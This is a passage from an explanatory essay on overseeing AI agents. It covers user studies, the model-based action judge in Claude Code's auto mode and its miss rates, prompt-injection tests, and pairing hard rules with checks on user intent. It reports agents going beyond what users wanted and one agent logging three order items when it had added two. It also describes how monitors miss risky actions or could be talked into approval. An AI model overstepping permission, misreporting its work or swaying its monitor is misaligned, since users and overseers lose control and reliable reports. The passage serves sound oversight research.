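The second study compared ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between formats.

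The researchers then built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, and compared it with the ordinary record of the run. The published averages imply that participants recognized 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface helped them find those errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

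Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's procedure seemed reasonable. They asked to see what had changed from the previous plan, what the agent had looked for but not found, and which alternatives it had passed over. They also wanted to suggest other options, not just accept or reject the agent's proposal, and preferred to get several questions at once.

To ask a useful question, the hospital robot would tell the nurse that corridor A is blocked, that corridor B would get the sample there by 9:55 with a small risk of damage, and that the robot doesn't know when the beds will move. The nurse could then choose corridor B, tell the robot to wait, or ask for the sample back. A request only to approve corridor B would leave out the facts the nurse needs to decide.

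### Approval prompts and automatic approval

Makers of coding agents have far more data on such questions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or change a file, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The difference suggests that people think more carefully about a plan than about one more command in a long series of requests. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, however, since most commands are harmless.

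Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 13.6% of cases. They stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual.

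Claude Code's auto mode, the default for many users since August 2026, replaces most of these prompts with a language model that blocks risky actions. The model stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so asking them as well would have added very little.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the project, and a model judges every other action. If the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. In an early test, the model blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

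In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A shield doesn't settle this question of the user's purpose either.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios where the user's permission was ambiguous. Many of these actions were file edits that never reached the judging model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that risky actions may pass when the user's intent is unclear.

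Anthropic commissioned a comparison with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but it tested only prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review. Little of this gap comes from the judging model, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode. OpenAI has since released a new version of the automatic review.

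### The agent's own explanation

In auto mode, Anthropic doesn't show the judging model the agent's explanation for changing its plan, so that the agent can't talk the model into approving a bad action. Anthropic also withholds tool output, because attackers hide instructions there. When Anthropic included both, the model did worse at catching actions that went too far.

Anthropic leaves tool output out of the judging model's input. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the judging model can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A check on where each value came from could settle this, but it would need the missing tool output.

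Explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. In one session that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to an online food order. The participant believed this, but the agent had added only two.

An omission can be even harder to catch than a false statement. If the robot reports that corridor A is blocked, the nurse can check the camera image. But if it reports only that it is taking corridor B, the nurse may not realize there was a choice. A reviewer can therefore use an explanation to decide what to check, but should get the evidence from the trace and the sensors. A program can also report some obstacles without relying on the agent, for instance by listing every tool call that returned an error.

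### Combining hard rules with a judgment of purpose

None of these methods guarantees that a change serves the principal.

| Method | What it compares the agent's work with | When it acts | Errors in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | The user's request | Before the action | Missed 23% of misaligned actions with its best model |
| AgentTether | The goal and advice from a failed run | After a tool returns | Lost 5 tasks that advice alone had solved |
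| LivePlan | Standard phases of work | Before the action | Spoiled 11 successful runs on SWE-bench Pro |
| LiveAsset | The user's earlier corrections | After the tools, before the reply | Passed 10 of 78 runs with a requirement unmet |
| Auto mode | The user's messages and rules about risk | Before the action | Missed 17% of actions that went too far |
| A person | Their own wishes | Whenever the agent asks | Missed 11 of 24 wrong answers |

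A shield can guarantee, under its assumptions, that the robot stays out of the operating area, but it has no information about why the nurse sent the robot. It can be combined with a check on the nurse's goal if the shield's hard rules apply first and no later judgment can override them. The shield would remove every detour that breaks a rule. A language model would compare the remaining detours with the nurse's request, and the robot would ask the nurse about doubtful cases. If the model or the nurse makes a mistake, the robot may deliver the sample late, but it won't enter the operating area without clearance.

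The division works only if a program can enforce the hard rules without the judging model. Anthropic's auto mode has "hard denies" for actions such as sending private code to an outside server. The judging model is supposed never to approve these actions, but it has to detect them first, and in Anthropic's early test it missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data out. A program could enforce a hard rule without the model by blocking the agent's network access to every server that isn't on an approved list.

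Hard rules also affect how often the agent needs to ask. Let p be the probability that a change the model has passed is wrong, d the probability that the principal notices, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile if

p · d · L > c

With DeAction's rates, the chance p that the detour was wrong was 14% in the robot example. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study noticed about 54% of errors. If the nurse does as well and a wrong detour means spending 20 minutes on a new blood sample, asking her saves about 1.5 minutes on average, so the robot should ask if she can answer in one minute. If the new sample takes only five minutes, asking saves about 0.4 minutes, which is less than the time she needs to answer, and the robot should go ahead without asking.

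The hard rules cap L only for the harms they cover, and the robot's three rules don't protect an irreplaceable sample. The hospital can add a hard rule that the robot must ask the nurse to confirm a new route for such a sample, and may not change the route until the nurse does. A monitor can enforce this as easily as the clearance rule, but it can't detect whether the nurse read the question before confirming, so the hospital should keep such questions rare.
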